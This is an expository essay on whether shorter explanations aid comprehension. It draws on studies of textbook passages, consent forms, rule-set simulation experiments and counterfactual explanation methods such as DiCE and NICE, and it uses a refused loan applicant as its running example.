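Later work found that leaving gaps in a text helps only some knowledgeable readers. In 2007, O'Reilly and McNamara gave 143 college students a text that spelled out either many or few of the connections between its ideas. The text with few connections helped knowledgeable students only if they were less skilled readers. Knowledgeable students who read well did better with the connected text, probably because skilled readers actively make connections without gaps to prompt them. The case for leaving gaps is therefore weak even for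 knowledgeable readers, while the finding that beginners need connections has held up better.

Most applicants know little about credit scoring, so a bank that tested its letters only on loan officers could easily choose a version that leaves out too much for Alice to understand it.

The fuller texts in McNamara and Kintsch's experiments were longer only because they added connections, so the results don't show that length itself helps beginners. They also don't contradict the Kent State experiments. Many of the sentences deleted there, such as a remark that the small bones of the ear fit together into a lever, elaborated on a main idea without connecting it to the next one. The passage about hearing described a sequence of steps, and the short version still gave all ten main ideas in order. Cutting every other step would have shortened the text further but probably made it much worse.

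### Consent forms

Medical consent forms are more like a bank's letter than textbooks are, because people read them because of a decision that affects them. Before joining a clinical trial, a person has to learn its purpose, its risks and what will happen to her. The forms have grown long, and many people in research ethics worry that participants don't understand them.

In a study published in 2017, Grady and colleagues tested this within START, an international trial of when people with HIV should begin treatment. They randomly assigned 77 clinics to use the standard consent form and 77 to use a concise one, which was about a third as long and easier to read. They analysed answers from 4,229 participants.

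The main question was whether participants understood why the trial used randomisation to assign people to early or later treatment. This is a good test of comprehension because patients often assume that a doctor has chosen their treatment to suit them. Of those given the standard form, 82 per cent understood, compared with 80.2 per cent of those given the concise form.

The researchers had designed a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance. They set the margin at 7.5 percentage points. With S for the share who understood after the standard form and C for the share after the concise form, they could call the concise form non-inferior only if the data ruled out

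S − C ≥ 7.5 percentage points

The estimated gap, adjusted for differences between clinics, was 0.75 points (95 per cent confidence interval −3.8 to 5.2). The whole interval lies within the margin, so the concise form passed. The groups also didn't differ significantly in total comprehension scores or in satisfaction with the consent process.

Cutting the consent form to a third of its length made no clear difference to comprehension scores in more than 4,000 people, though the confidence interval is compatible with a benefit or a loss of a few points. This is strong evidence that writers of consent forms can remove two-thirds of the words without much loss of understanding. It is also evidence against length being the main barrier to understanding. If the standard form had overloaded its readers, the shorter one should have raised their scores.

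But participants also learned about the trial from clinic staff, who explained it and answered questions, and some may have barely read the form. A result of "no worse" can therefore mean that people learned as much from the short form as from the long one, or that they learned little from either.

An earlier review by Flory and Emanuel suggests that conversation helps people understand. Six of 15 trials of improved consent forms, many of them shorter or simpler, found a significant gain in understanding. Three of five trials that gave participants more time to talk with staff found a significant gain, and the other two came close to significance. The longer conversations gave people more information, but they also let people ask about whatever they hadn't understood. This supports Walton's proposal that the explainer should check the listener's understanding at the end. It also suggests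 that a bank might help Alice more by offering her a telephone call than by shortening its letter.

### From a lesson to a refusal

Most of the textbook experiments tested what people remembered once they no longer had the text, but Alice can reread her letter. In one of the Kent State experiments, having the text available made a bigger difference than its length did. Students scored 78 per cent on the main ideas with the passage in front of them, compared with 32 per cent when they had read it two days earlier.

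Students who could consult the passage while answering still did better with the short version, scoring 86 per cent against 73 per cent with the long one. With the passage on hearing, the scores on short questions were 91 and 74 per cent. The two comparisons included only 33 and 22 students, but the pattern makes sense, since people find an answer more easily when there is less text around it.

However, most of these comparisons are between texts of several hundred words and texts at least three or four times as long. Alice's two counterfactuals are a sentence each, and the longer one lists only four more changes. She is unlikely to lose the letter's main point among those changes the way students lost ten main ideas among 30 other sentences.

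Alice's four extra changes are also part of the bank's answer, unlike the remark about the bones of the ear, which students could delete and still describe how hearing works. To find out whether she would understand more without the four changes, researchers would have to give people explanations with different numbers of conditions and ask them to predict what a model will decide.

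## Experiments with short and long rules and models

In experiments that come close to this, computer scientists show people shorter and longer versions of the rules or formula a model follows, and ask what the model will do in a new case. This simulation task tests comprehension directly, because liking an explanation doesn't help anyone get the answer right. The explanations cover whole models, while Alice's letter covers one decision. But the experiments vary length by a few lines or features at a time, which is closer to her case than cutting a chapter to a fifth of its length.

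### Rules about aliens

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, told people that a machine-learning system had studied some aliens and worked out what food each would enjoy or what medicine each needed. Nobody could know anything about the aliens beforehand, so participants had to use the rules on the screen. Here is one set of rules about food, with brackets added:

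- calm, or (nodding and sunny) → spices, or (vegetables and grains)
- (rainy and grumpy), or calm → dairy, or vegetables

Suppose an alien is nodding and grumpy on a sunny day. The first rule applies, because the alien is nodding and it is sunny. The second doesn't, because the alien isn't calm and it isn't raining.

Participants answered three kinds of question. A simulation question asked what the alien should eat. Spices or vegetables with grains would be correct, but vegetables alone would not. A verification question might ask whether the alien would be satisfied with rice and carrots. It would, because rice is a grain and carrots are vegetables. A counterfactual question might ask whether that answer would change if it were rainy instead of sunny. It wouldn't, because the second rule would then apply and carrots alone would satisfy it.

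The researchers ran three experiments, each with a food version and a medicine version. One varied the size of the rule set, which had 2, 5 or 10 lines and either 2 or 5 terms after each arrow. Another varied the number of cognitive chunks, here meaning newly defined concepts, using 1, 3 or 5. The last varied how often the conditions describing the alien appeared in the rules.

Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, but analysed only 367 people's answers. Almost all the others had failed the practice questions. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), the conference version of the work, suggests that laypeople found the tasks hard because the researchers had designed them with expert users in mind. The results therefore describe people who are good at following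 logical rules. Longer rule sets might have caused more trouble for the 533 people left out.

The table shows how much each change added to the time people took. It covers only questions that they answered correctly.

| Change to the rules | Food: extra seconds | Medicine: extra seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term after the arrow | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more cognitive chunk | 5.9 | 6.0 |
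| Giving the chunks names | 7.9 | 13.0 |
| One more appearance of the alien's conditions | 0.9 | 1.9 |

At these rates, people needed eight or nine seconds more for ten lines than for two, and about 24 seconds more for five chunks than for one.

The effects of chunks and of naming them were statistically significant in both versions, but the effect of repeating conditions was not significant in either. Lage and colleagues' table shows that the effects of lines and terms were significant only for medicine, although their text says only for food. They corrected for running many tests by dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. Their tables list 66 tests, so a p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect) had to be below about 0.0008. The p-value for an extra line was 0.00001 for medicine and 0.003 for food, so only the medicine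 result was significant. The estimated effects are nearly the same in both versions, so the error in the text matters little.

An extra chunk probably made the task harder than an extra line did because people could skip lines. Someone looking for rules about a nodding alien has more text to search when there are more lines, but can pass over any line that doesn't mention nodding. The researchers made sure that people needed every chunk to reach the answer, so each extra chunk added to the reasoning. Alice's five changes are more like lines if she can check them one at a time, and more like chunks if they depend on each other.

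### Naming a concept

Lage and colleagues found that people were slower when a rule used a name for a combination of conditions, though the researchers had expected names to help. Without a name, a rule might read "weekend and (checking the news or coughing) → fruit". With one, a separate line first defines "windy" as "checking the news or coughing", and the rule becomes "weekend and windy → fruit". The second version has shorter lines and breaks the reasoning into smaller parts. The researchers suggest that the extra definitions may have made the rules harder to scan, or that people would rather find an answer in one long line than in two short ones.

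The names also had little chance to help. Each appeared only twice after its definition, and calling a coughing alien "windy" doesn't draw on what people already know the way "CIA" does. In 2016, Schmid and colleagues found that concepts people could recognise sometimes made simulation faster. A name may therefore save time only for readers who already know the term or will meet it often.

In an earlier version of the research, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), Narayanan, Chen and colleagues gave a different ranking, reporting that extra lines slowed people the most. They asked only verification questions and analysed 452 of their 600 recruits. Each line added 3.8 seconds for food and 3.3 for medicine, three or four times as much as in 2019, but each chunk added more, at 8.4 and 4.6 seconds. Going from the fewest lines to the most added about 30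 seconds for food and 26 for medicine, while going from the fewest chunks to the most added 34 and 18, so neither had a consistently larger effect.

The rule sets and questions differed between the two versions, so a designer can't assume that an extra line always adds one second, or four. In both versions, people took longer when there were more lines and chunks, and longer still when the chunks had names.

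### Speed and accuracy

None of the changes in the 2019 experiments had a statistically significant effect on how often people answered correctly, but people did answer faster with the shorter rule sets. The experiments therefore support the claim that shorter explanations are easier to understand if understanding is measured by speed, but they don't clearly support it if understanding is measured by accuracy.

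Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy first and speed second. They think this made people spend more time on hard questions instead of getting them wrong, and that a time limit would have turned the delays into mistakes. Their pilot studies give this some support, since people were much less accurate when they had to hurry. However, the researchers don't report whether hurrying reduced accuracy more with long rule sets than with short ones, as it should have if they are right.

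A lack of significant effects also doesn't prove that accuracy was unaffected. In both versions of the experiment on size, people did somewhat worse with more terms after the arrow. The estimates imply that the odds of a correct answer were about 30 per cent lower with five terms than with two. With so many tests, this difference could be due to chance. There was no sign of a decline with extra lines.

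Slower answers can be more accurate. In the medicine version of the 2018 study, people took longer as the number of chunks rose but made fewer mistakes, whereas extra lines made them both slower and less accurate. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that some kinds of complexity make people think more carefully. The gain in accuracy from chunks didn't reappear in 2019, so it is weak evidence that chunks help, but measuring only time would have missed that possibility.

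Speed matters most to people who use explanations all day. A loan officer with 50 applications to check may skip or misread an explanation that takes an extra half-minute to read. Accuracy is a better measure than speed for Alice, because she will probably read only one letter, about something she cares about, and can spend all evening on it.

In the 2019 experiments, people also rated rule sets with more lines, terms or chunks as harder to use. Their ratings mostly followed their response times. Lage and colleagues warn that this pattern may not hold elsewhere, because people on Mechanical Turk earn more per hour by working faster and so had a reason to dislike anything that slowed them down.

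The kind of question affected accuracy much more than length did. In the experiment on size, counterfactual questions took 14 seconds longer than simulation questions for food and 21 seconds longer for medicine. The odds of a correct answer were about a fifth as high for food and a quarter as high for medicine, though guessing would be right half the time. People had to work through the rules twice, once for the alien as it was and once after the change. Alice would have to do something similar to find out from a bank's rules whether a better credit score would have got her the loan. A counterfactual explanation would give her the answer directly, which may help more than shortening the rules.

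### A price formula with two features or eight

Rules either apply or don't, but many models add up numbers. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested one that predicted the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total. The shorter version of the model used two features:

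price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For an apartment with one bathroom and 540 square feet, the prediction is $350,000 + $540,000 − $260,000 = $630,000. The longer version kept these numbers and added six features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. Some people saw the formula, while others saw only its predictions. The experiments varied how many features the model used, but everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment.

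The researchers rounded the predictions to the nearest $100,000 and chose apartments for which the two versions of the model almost always agreed, so any difference in what people did came from how the researchers presented the model. Fewer features clearly helped with only one of the three outcomes they measured.

That outcome was simulation, which the first two experiments measured by asking people to guess the model's prediction before they saw it. People who saw the two-feature formula came closest, while those who saw the eight-feature formula were furthest off, even compared with people who saw no formula. The researchers noticed this last result only after looking at the data, but it appeared in both experiments.

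This is some of the best evidence that a shorter explanation can improve comprehension, but part of the advantage may come from easier arithmetic. Adding two products and subtracting a constant is much easier than adding eight products, even for someone who understands that each feature raises or lowers the price by a fixed amount. People with calculators might have found the two formulas about equally easy to use. The eight-feature formula may also have confused people by lowering the price for each additional room, which it did to compensate for what it had already added for bedrooms and bathrooms.

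Fewer features didn't make people more willing to follow the model. After seeing the model's prediction, people gave their own estimate of the price. On average, people shown the two-feature formula gave estimates no closer to the prediction than people shown only the predictions of the eight-feature model. People would have been more accurate if they had copied the model. In the first experiment, those with the short formula said they were slightly more confident in the model, but they didn't follow it more closely.

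People who follow a model closely may just have agreed with it from the start. In the third experiment, the researchers therefore asked for an estimate before and after people saw the prediction, and calculated the "weight of advice":

weight of advice = |second estimate − first estimate| / |prediction − first estimate|

If someone first guesses $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and changes her estimate to $1.2 million, she has moved halfway to the prediction, so the weight is 0.5. The weight also did not differ significantly between people with the two-feature formula and people with the hidden eight-feature model.

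The remaining outcome was whether people noticed the model's mistakes. Both versions valued each bathroom at $350,000 regardless of the number of bedrooms. For an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, the short formula gives $1,516,000, which is far too high. In the first two experiments, people who saw a formula stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who didn't, even though the formula showed the cause of the error. The number of features had a less consistent effect on people's estimates for this apartment, with no clear difference in the first experiment, a borderline one in the second and a clear one in the third.

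The third experiment found no difference between people who saw a formula and those who didn't. Its participants had estimated the prices of all the apartments before they saw the model, so they may already have noticed the odd number of bathrooms. The researchers suspected that a formula draws people's attention away from the apartment itself. In the fourth experiment, which used only the two-feature model, they showed some people a message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the formula did worse again without the message, but no worse with it.

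Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues describe the problem as information overload. That is plausible for eight features, but the short formula has only three numbers, few enough for anyone to remember. People may have been looking at the bathrooms and floor area because the formula used them, and not at the bedrooms, which it left out. If so, shortening the formula further wouldn't have helped, whereas the message did help by adding information. The researchers also suggest asking people for their own estimates first and hiding the formula until they request it.

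A bank whose employees review a model's decisions might therefore want to flag unusual applications for them. An employee who knows the credit formula by heart could predict that the model will refuse someone who has just moved from abroad and has no local credit history, without considering whether the formula makes sense for that person.

### Leaving things out and simplifying them

The apartment buyers' formula described the model exactly. Most explanations of complicated models do not, and *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes two ways they fall short. Soundness is how far each part of an explanation is true of the system. Completeness is how much of the system the explanation covers. "Your income counted against you" may be sound, but it is incomplete if other factors counted too. "We lend to everyone who earns $35,000" is unsound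 if the bank also looks at debt.

A program can shorten an explanation by making it less complete, such as by dropping four of Alice's five reasons, or less sound, such as by replacing a complicated model with one simple rule.

Kulesza and colleagues tested soundness and completeness separately with a system that recommended music. The system found the 15 listeners whose taste was most like the participant's, took artists from their collections, and chose songs using 100 decision trees. A decision tree reaches a prediction through a series of questions, such as whether a song is louder than a certain level. The most sound explanation showed a sample of the actual trees, the medium one showed a single tree that approximated all 100, and the least sound showed a rule about only one feature. More complete explanations listed more of the 15 listeners, and the most complete included a flow chart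 of the whole process.

Seventeen people with no background in computer science each listened to up to eight recommended songs and received one of four sets of explanations on paper. After each song, a researcher asked why they thought the system had chosen it. The researchers subtracted the number of incorrect statements each person made about the system from the number of correct ones and converted the result to a score from 0 to 10.

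| Soundness | Completeness | How well people described the system | Trust in the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Three of the four best scores | Mostly high |
| Low | High | Second-best average | The three lowest ratings |
| High | Low | Among the worst | Higher than with low soundness |
| Medium | Medium | Mostly near the bottom | Higher than with low soundness |

In the study by Kulesza and colleagues, people with the most complete explanations did better and found them more worth the effort of reading. The researchers had expected these explanations to overwhelm people and the medium ones to work best.

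The flow chart seems to have been one reason. People didn't look at it often, but half of those who referred to it described the process correctly, a higher share than for any other sheet. Otherwise, participants tended to talk about features of the song, such as its loudness, and seldom about how the system had used them.

More complete explanations also seem to have led people to fill gaps with fewer wrong guesses. Every participant at some point assumed that the system used information it didn't have, such as the tone of the singer's voice. Those with the most complete explanations named an average of 4.6 features that the system didn't use, compared with 6.3 for the others. People whose explanations were both sound and complete were also more convinced that nothing important was missing. These results support the concern that Alice will fill in the rest of a short explanation wrongly.

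More detail didn't always help. The more complete explanations also included how certain the system was about each song, but only two people mentioned this. Soundness had drawbacks too. People who saw the real trees looked at the flow chart about half as often as those who saw the one-feature rule, and they expressed more than twice as much uncertainty or need for further detail as everyone else. They seem to have used up their attention on the hardest sheet. But the simplest rule made people suspicious. One participant couldn't understand why the explanations kept mentioning loudness and nothing else.

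Each group had only four or five people, so a couple of unusual participants could have changed the ranking. The scoring may also have favoured fuller explanations, because people who have read more about a system can make more correct statements about it. The textbook experiments had the opposite bias, since they tested only ideas that appeared in both versions. This difference probably explains much of why the short version did better in the textbook experiments and the long version did better here.

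A bank that followed Kulesza and colleagues' advice would choose a complete but simplified account over a precise account of one factor, if it couldn't offer both. It might tell Alice all five factors and roughly how much each counted. That could give her a fair picture of the model, as long as the bank told her the weights were approximate.

### Rules that people can use and rules that they accept

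Researchers have also disagreed about whether people understand small models better than large ones. In an experiment on credit scoring published in 2011, Huysmans and colleagues found that people answered questions about larger models more slowly and less accurately. Format also affected accuracy, which was highest with a table. In the same year, Allahyari and Lavesson reported that larger models could sometimes be more understandable. The studies' different methods help reconcile these results. Huysmans and colleagues tested whether people could use the models, while Allahyari and Lavesson asked for people's opinions of them.

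In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) distinguish comprehensibility from plausibility. They call one model more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it as an explanation.

Their extreme example is a model that always predicts the most common outcome. If a bank refused most applicants, such a model would refuse everyone. Alice could predict its every decision after hearing one short sentence, but she would be unlikely to accept "we refuse everyone" as a reason for refusing her. The example also shows a limit of simulation tasks, since a person can predict every decision a model makes without knowing whether any of them is sensible.

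Fürnkranz and colleagues tested plausibility using computer-generated rules about traffic accidents, the quality of life in cities, film ratings and poisonous mushrooms. Under one rule, for example, a mushroom is poisonous if its veil is white and its stalk is silky below the ring. They paired shorter rules with longer ones that applied to about the same number of cases. People said which rule in each pair seemed more plausible, and how strongly they preferred it. Across the whole project, which included experiments on other influences, 390 people made nearly 3,000 judgements.

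The researchers found no sign that people preferred shorter rules, and on two of the four topics people somewhat preferred longer ones. They had deliberately chosen topics on which participants could understand a rule but couldn't reliably tell whether it was true, and they told participants not to worry about checking the rules. The preference is therefore evidence of what sounds convincing to people who don't know the answer, not evidence that longer rules are easier to apply.

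A rule's content can matter more than its number of conditions. In earlier work by Paulheim, people gave high ratings to a rule that a city has a high quality of life if it has hosted the summer Olympics. They gave low ratings to one that required at least one music recording and at least 22 companies or organisations. Both rules predicted well, and anyone could apply either. But people could imagine why an Olympic city might be pleasant to live in, while the numbers of recordings and companies seemed arbitrary. The rule people preferred was also the shorter one.

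The two studies used similar material but gave people different tasks. Lage and colleagues' participants had to read and combine conditions to find the right meal for an alien, so each extra condition could slow them down. Fürnkranz and colleagues' participants only had to say whether a rule about mushrooms sounded right, so they could treat extra conditions as extra support. A designer who wants people to apply a rule quickly has a reason to keep it short, but its shortness isn't a reason to expect them to believe it more.

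In 2015, Bussone and colleagues studied systems that help clinicians make decisions. Overly detailed explanations increased clinicians' trust but also made them rely on the system too much, while short explanations, or none at all, prevented this but reduced trust. A hospital that compared long and short explanations only by asking doctors how much they trusted the system would therefore choose the long ones, and wouldn't learn in time whether doctors had stopped checking the system's advice.

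## Changing few features or changing features little

Removing a change from a counterfactual, unlike deleting a line from a page of rules, may require making the remaining changes larger so that the model still approves the applicant. Alice needed $15,000 more income when nothing else about her changed, but only $4,000 more when four other things also improved. Designers therefore often have to choose between sparsity (changing few features) and proximity (keeping the total change small). How much the two conflict depends on how designers measure the total change.

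### Three measures of a change

If a counterfactual changes the features by amounts δ₁, δ₂ and so on, the usual measures are:

L0 = the number of changes that aren't zero

L1 = |δ₁| + |δ₂| + …

L2 = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …)

L0 measures sparsity, while L1 and L2 measure proximity. In a city with a grid of streets, L1 is the distance a taxi drives between two points and L2 is the straight-line distance. L0 ignores the size of each change. Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2022) point out in *NICE* that L0 treats a raise of $200 and a raise of $10,000 as equal.

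Consider a model that scores applicants on four features with weights of 2, 1, 1 and 1. An applicant is 7 points short of approval, so the changes have to satisfy

2δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + δ₄ = 7

For each number of features, this table gives the change with the smallest L2:

| Features changed (L0) | Change | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | (2, 1, 1, 1) | 5 | 2.65 |
| 3 | (2.33, 1.17, 1.17, 0) | 4.67 | 2.86 |
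| 2 | (2.8, 1.4, 0, 0) | 4.2 | 3.13 |
| 1 | (3.5, 0, 0, 0) | 3.5 | 3.5 |

As the number of changed features falls, L2 rises and L1 falls. L2 squares each change, so one large change adds more to it than several small ones. It is smallest when the change is spread across all four features in proportion to their weights. L1 adds the same amount for every unit of change, so it is smallest when the whole change is made to the first feature, which adds the most points per unit. In this example, a designer has to give up sparsity to minimise L2 but not to minimise L1.

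L1 and sparsity can still conflict. Suppose the first feature can rise by only 3, which adds at most 6 of the 7 points needed. The applicant could still change just one feature by raising any of the others by 7, but L1 would then be 7. Changing two features, by (3, 1, 0, 0), gives an L1 of only 4. The smallest L1 does not always come with few changes, either. The applicant could also gain the last point by raising each of the other three features by 1/3, which gives the same L1 of 4 but changes all four features.

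### The original objective and the choice of units

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, turned the search for a counterfactual into a problem that standard software can solve. Their program looks for the case x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original case, f(x′) is the model's output for the counterfactual and y′ is the output the person wants. The first term is a penalty for missing that output. The program keeps raising λ, the weight on the penalty, and searching again until the output is close enough. The second term is the distance from the original case, for which they suggest a scaled version of L1:

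d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, a measure of how much the feature varies. For incomes of $10,000, $20,000, $30,000, $40,000 and $200,000, the median is $30,000. The distances from it are $20,000, $10,000, $0, $10,000 and $170,000. Their median, $10,000, is the MAD, so the very high income has no effect on it. Wachter and colleagues chose L1 partly because it tends to produce sparse answers, which they expected people to find easier to understand.

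Scaling is necessary because L1 and L2, unlike L0, depend on the units. Suppose the second feature in the worked example is time in months, with a weight of 1 point per month. Recording it in years changes the weight to 12. The smallest L1 then comes from raising the second feature by 7/12 of a year, or 0.58, instead of raising the first by 3.5. The model makes the same decisions, but the applicant gets different advice.

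Wachter and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade-point average (GPA) and their score on the law school entrance exam. They asked what would give each student an average prediction. One student had a low exam score, and the answer depended heavily on the distance:

| Distance minimised | GPA | Exam score |
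|---|---|---|
| None (the student's real record) | 2.7 | 18.3 |
| L2 without scaling | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| L2 with scaling | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| L1 with scaling | 2.7 | 34.9 |

American universities usually award GPAs of up to 4, so nobody could achieve 8.4. The program produced this value because GPAs span a much smaller range than exam scores, which makes even a huge change in GPA look small. With scaled L1, GPA stayed the same for all five students in the demonstration.

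The same demonstration shows that a sparse counterfactual can hide a feature the model uses. For the two black students, the scaled L1 counterfactuals changed their race to white as well as their exam score, which revealed that the model used race. The explanations for the three white students mentioned only the exam. Wachter and colleagues warn against concluding that a feature was irrelevant because a counterfactual leaves it unchanged. A white student who read only her own explanation could easily conclude that race didn't matter.

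Scaling reduces the influence of units, but the result then depends on whose data the designer uses. With invented deviations, and assuming that Alice's five-change explanation includes 20 more points on her credit score and a loan $1,000 smaller, the distances are:

| Feature | MAD | One change, scaled | Five changes, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $10,000 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Credit score | 50 points | 0 | 0.4 |
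| Debt | $5,000 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Years in job | 4 years | 0 | 0.25 |
| Size of loan | $5,000 | 0 | 0.2 |
| **L1** | | **1.5** | **1.65** |
| **L2** | | **1.5** | **0.76** |

The single change is slightly closer by L1, but the five changes are about half as far away by L2. If the deviation of incomes were a little smaller, at $8,000, the L1 distance would be 1.88 for the single change and 1.75 for the five changes, so the five changes would be closer by both measures. A bank could switch from one explanation to the other by calculating the deviations from a different group of applicants.

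### Charging for each changed feature

The version that Verma and colleagues give in their review adds a separate term for sparsity:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′) + g(x′ − x)

The suggested choices for the sparsity penalty g are L0 and L1. If the distance d is already a form of L1, adding an L1 penalty mostly changes how heavily each feature counts. An L0 penalty adds the same amount for every feature that changes, however small the change.

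Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning*, make this price explicit by defining the cost of a counterfactual as

cost = L2 + γ × L0

In the worked example without the cap, the optimal number of changes is four if γ is below 0.21, three if it is between 0.21 and 0.27, two if it is between 0.27 and 0.37, and one if it is above 0.37. Laugel and colleagues set γ to 1 in their experiments. The right value of γ can't be derived mathematically, because it represents how much extra change a person would accept to deal with one feature fewer.

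L0 is also hard to minimise. Many programs search by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the features in whichever direction reduces the loss. A feature adds 1 to L0 as soon as it changes and still adds only 1 however far it moves, so L0 gives the program no direction to follow. This is one reason several methods deal with sparsity after the search.

### Undoing changes after the search

*Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) presents DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), a method that gives people several different counterfactuals to choose from. Its search rewards proximity and variety but does not consider how many features change. After the search, DiCE restores slightly changed numerical features to their original values, one at a time, as long as the decision stays flipped. On all four datasets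 tested, this improved sparsity and proximity but made the counterfactuals less varied.

Laugel and colleagues' method, Growing Spheres, also works in two stages. It first creates random cases close to the original, then in wider and wider shells around it, until it finds one that the model classifies differently. Then it undoes the changes, starting with the smallest, and stops before the decision flips back.

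They tried it on a model that used 58 features to predict whether an article on the news site Mashable would get more than 1,400 shares. For 80 per cent of nearly 12,000 articles, the method changed nine features or fewer, and it never changed more than 17. In one case it changed only two. The model would have predicted success if the least popular article that the piece linked to had 2,016 more shares and the most popular articles with the same keywords averaged 913 more.

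Undoing changes can't resolve the trade-off in the worked example. The change (2, 1, 1, 1) earns exactly the 7 points needed, so undoing any part of it leaves the applicant short, and neither program would then enlarge the first change to 3.5. The method works in practice because searches tend to overshoot or to change features that contribute nothing. Undoing those changes makes the counterfactual both sparser and closer, which explains why DiCE improved on both measures at once. The method doesn't address the harder choice of whether to replace several small changes with one large one.

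### Copying from a real case

For a refused applicant, NICE, the method by Brughmans and colleagues, finds the most similar past applicant whom the model correctly approved. It tries copying each feature that differs between the two into the refused applicant's profile, keeps the most useful change, and repeats this until the model approves the altered profile. It always finds a counterfactual, because copying every differing feature reproduces the past applicant, whom the model approves.

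The versions differ in which feature they treat as most useful. The sparsity version picks the feature that changes the model's score the most, while the proximity version picks the one that changes it the most per unit of distance. A third version aims for plausibility, meaning resemblance to real cases.

The method can only copy values, not adjust them. If the past applicant in the worked example is higher by (3, 2, 2, 1), the sparsity version copies the first feature for 6 points and then the second for 2, giving (3, 2, 0, 0). Raising the second feature by 1 instead of 2 would have been enough.

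Brughmans and colleagues compared four versions of NICE with six other methods on 40 datasets and two kinds of model, producing explanations for 200 cases each time. They ranked the ten methods on every case, with 1 as the best. These are average ranks for some of the methods when the model was a neural network:

| Method | Sparsity | Proximity | Plausibility | Cases explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
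| NICE, sparsity version | 1.42 | 1.86 | 4.07 | 100% |
| NICE, proximity version | 1.67 | 1.72 | 4.15 | 100% |
| NICE, plausibility version | 3.33 | 3.48 | 3.27 | 100% |
| NICE, whole past case | 5.17 | 5.10 | 3.10 | 100% |
| DiCE | 3.67 | 4.85 | 6.61 | 70% |
| CFproto | 5.35 | 4.08 | 5.86 | 77% |

The sparsity and proximity versions did almost equally well on both measures, and their small difference in proximity could be due to chance. When the model was a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, the two versions tied on proximity. This fits the worked example, because the benchmark used a scaled L1 distance. The two measures can still rank methods differently. DiCE did better on sparsity than CFproto, which pulls counterfactuals towards typical cases, but CFproto did better on proximity.

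Across all the methods, sparsity ranks correlated with L1 ranks at about 0.83 for the neural network, and with L2 ranks at 0.76 to 0.78. These figures probably overstate the agreement, because a method that found no counterfactual got the worst rank on every measure. The ranks also don't show how many features any method changed.

The larger conflict was between sparsity and plausibility. Copying a whole past case gave the most plausible counterfactuals, but they did badly on both sparsity and proximity. They were also more durable. Brughmans and colleagues checked whether each counterfactual for the neural network would also have changed the random forest's decision, and found that 94 per cent of the whole past cases would have, compared with 68 per cent of the counterfactuals from the sparsity version. An applicant who follows sparse advice may therefore be more likely to find that it no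 longer works after the bank updates its model.

A strict limit on the number of features can leave people with no explanation. One of the other methods allowed at most two changes and explained only 63 per cent of the neural network's decisions and 48 per cent of the random forest's. The limit may not be the only reason, since that method also drew its changes from past cases.

### Offering several compromises

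All these methods settle the trade-off before the applicant sees anything. In 2020, Dandl and colleagues proposed postponing the choice. *counterfactuals* (2023), a paper about software that includes their method, describes how the method pursues four aims separately: changing the decision, staying close to the original case, changing few features and resembling real data. The method uses a genetic algorithm, which starts with many candidates and, over many rounds, keeps the better ones, combines them and alters them.

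The result is a Pareto set, in which switching from one candidate to another improves one aim only by worsening another. In the first table of the worked example, all four rows belong in the set if the aims are a small L0 and a small L2. If the designer measures proximity by L1 instead, only the single change remains, because it has both the smallest L0 and the smallest L1. With the cap on the first feature, two candidates remain, one with a single change and an L1 of 7 and the other with two changes and an L1 of 4. A bank could show Alice both kinds and let her decide.

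However, she might have to choose among many of them, and some might be useless to her. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) points out that some of the cases returned by Dandl and colleagues' method don't change the decision. It proposes ranking the aims by priority instead, so that a lower-priority aim counts only when candidates tie on the higher ones. The result then depends heavily on the order, since with the cap, putting sparsity first gives the single change of 7, and putting proximity first gives the two changes that add up to 4.

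### Moving towards a typical case

The sparsest counterfactuals in these methods are often just past the decision boundary between refusal and approval. *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) starts from a typical case, such as an applicant with average values. Its Sparse Explanation Value (SEV) is the smallest number of features that must be set to typical values to flip the decision.

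In one example, a model rates a person as high risk who rents, wants to borrow more than $10,000 and left education after high school. The typical low-risk person has a mortgage, wants to borrow between $5,000 and $10,000 and has a bachelor's degree. Reducing the loan isn't enough to change the applicant's rating, but also changing either the housing or the education is, so the SEV is 2.

Sun and colleagues also count in the other direction, starting from the typical person and substituting the applicant's features until the rating becomes high risk. That takes only one feature, the larger loan. The bank could truthfully say that the size of the loan is enough to make an otherwise typical applicant high risk, or that this applicant would need two changes to become low risk. An applicant who heard only the first might reduce the loan and be surprised by a second refusal.

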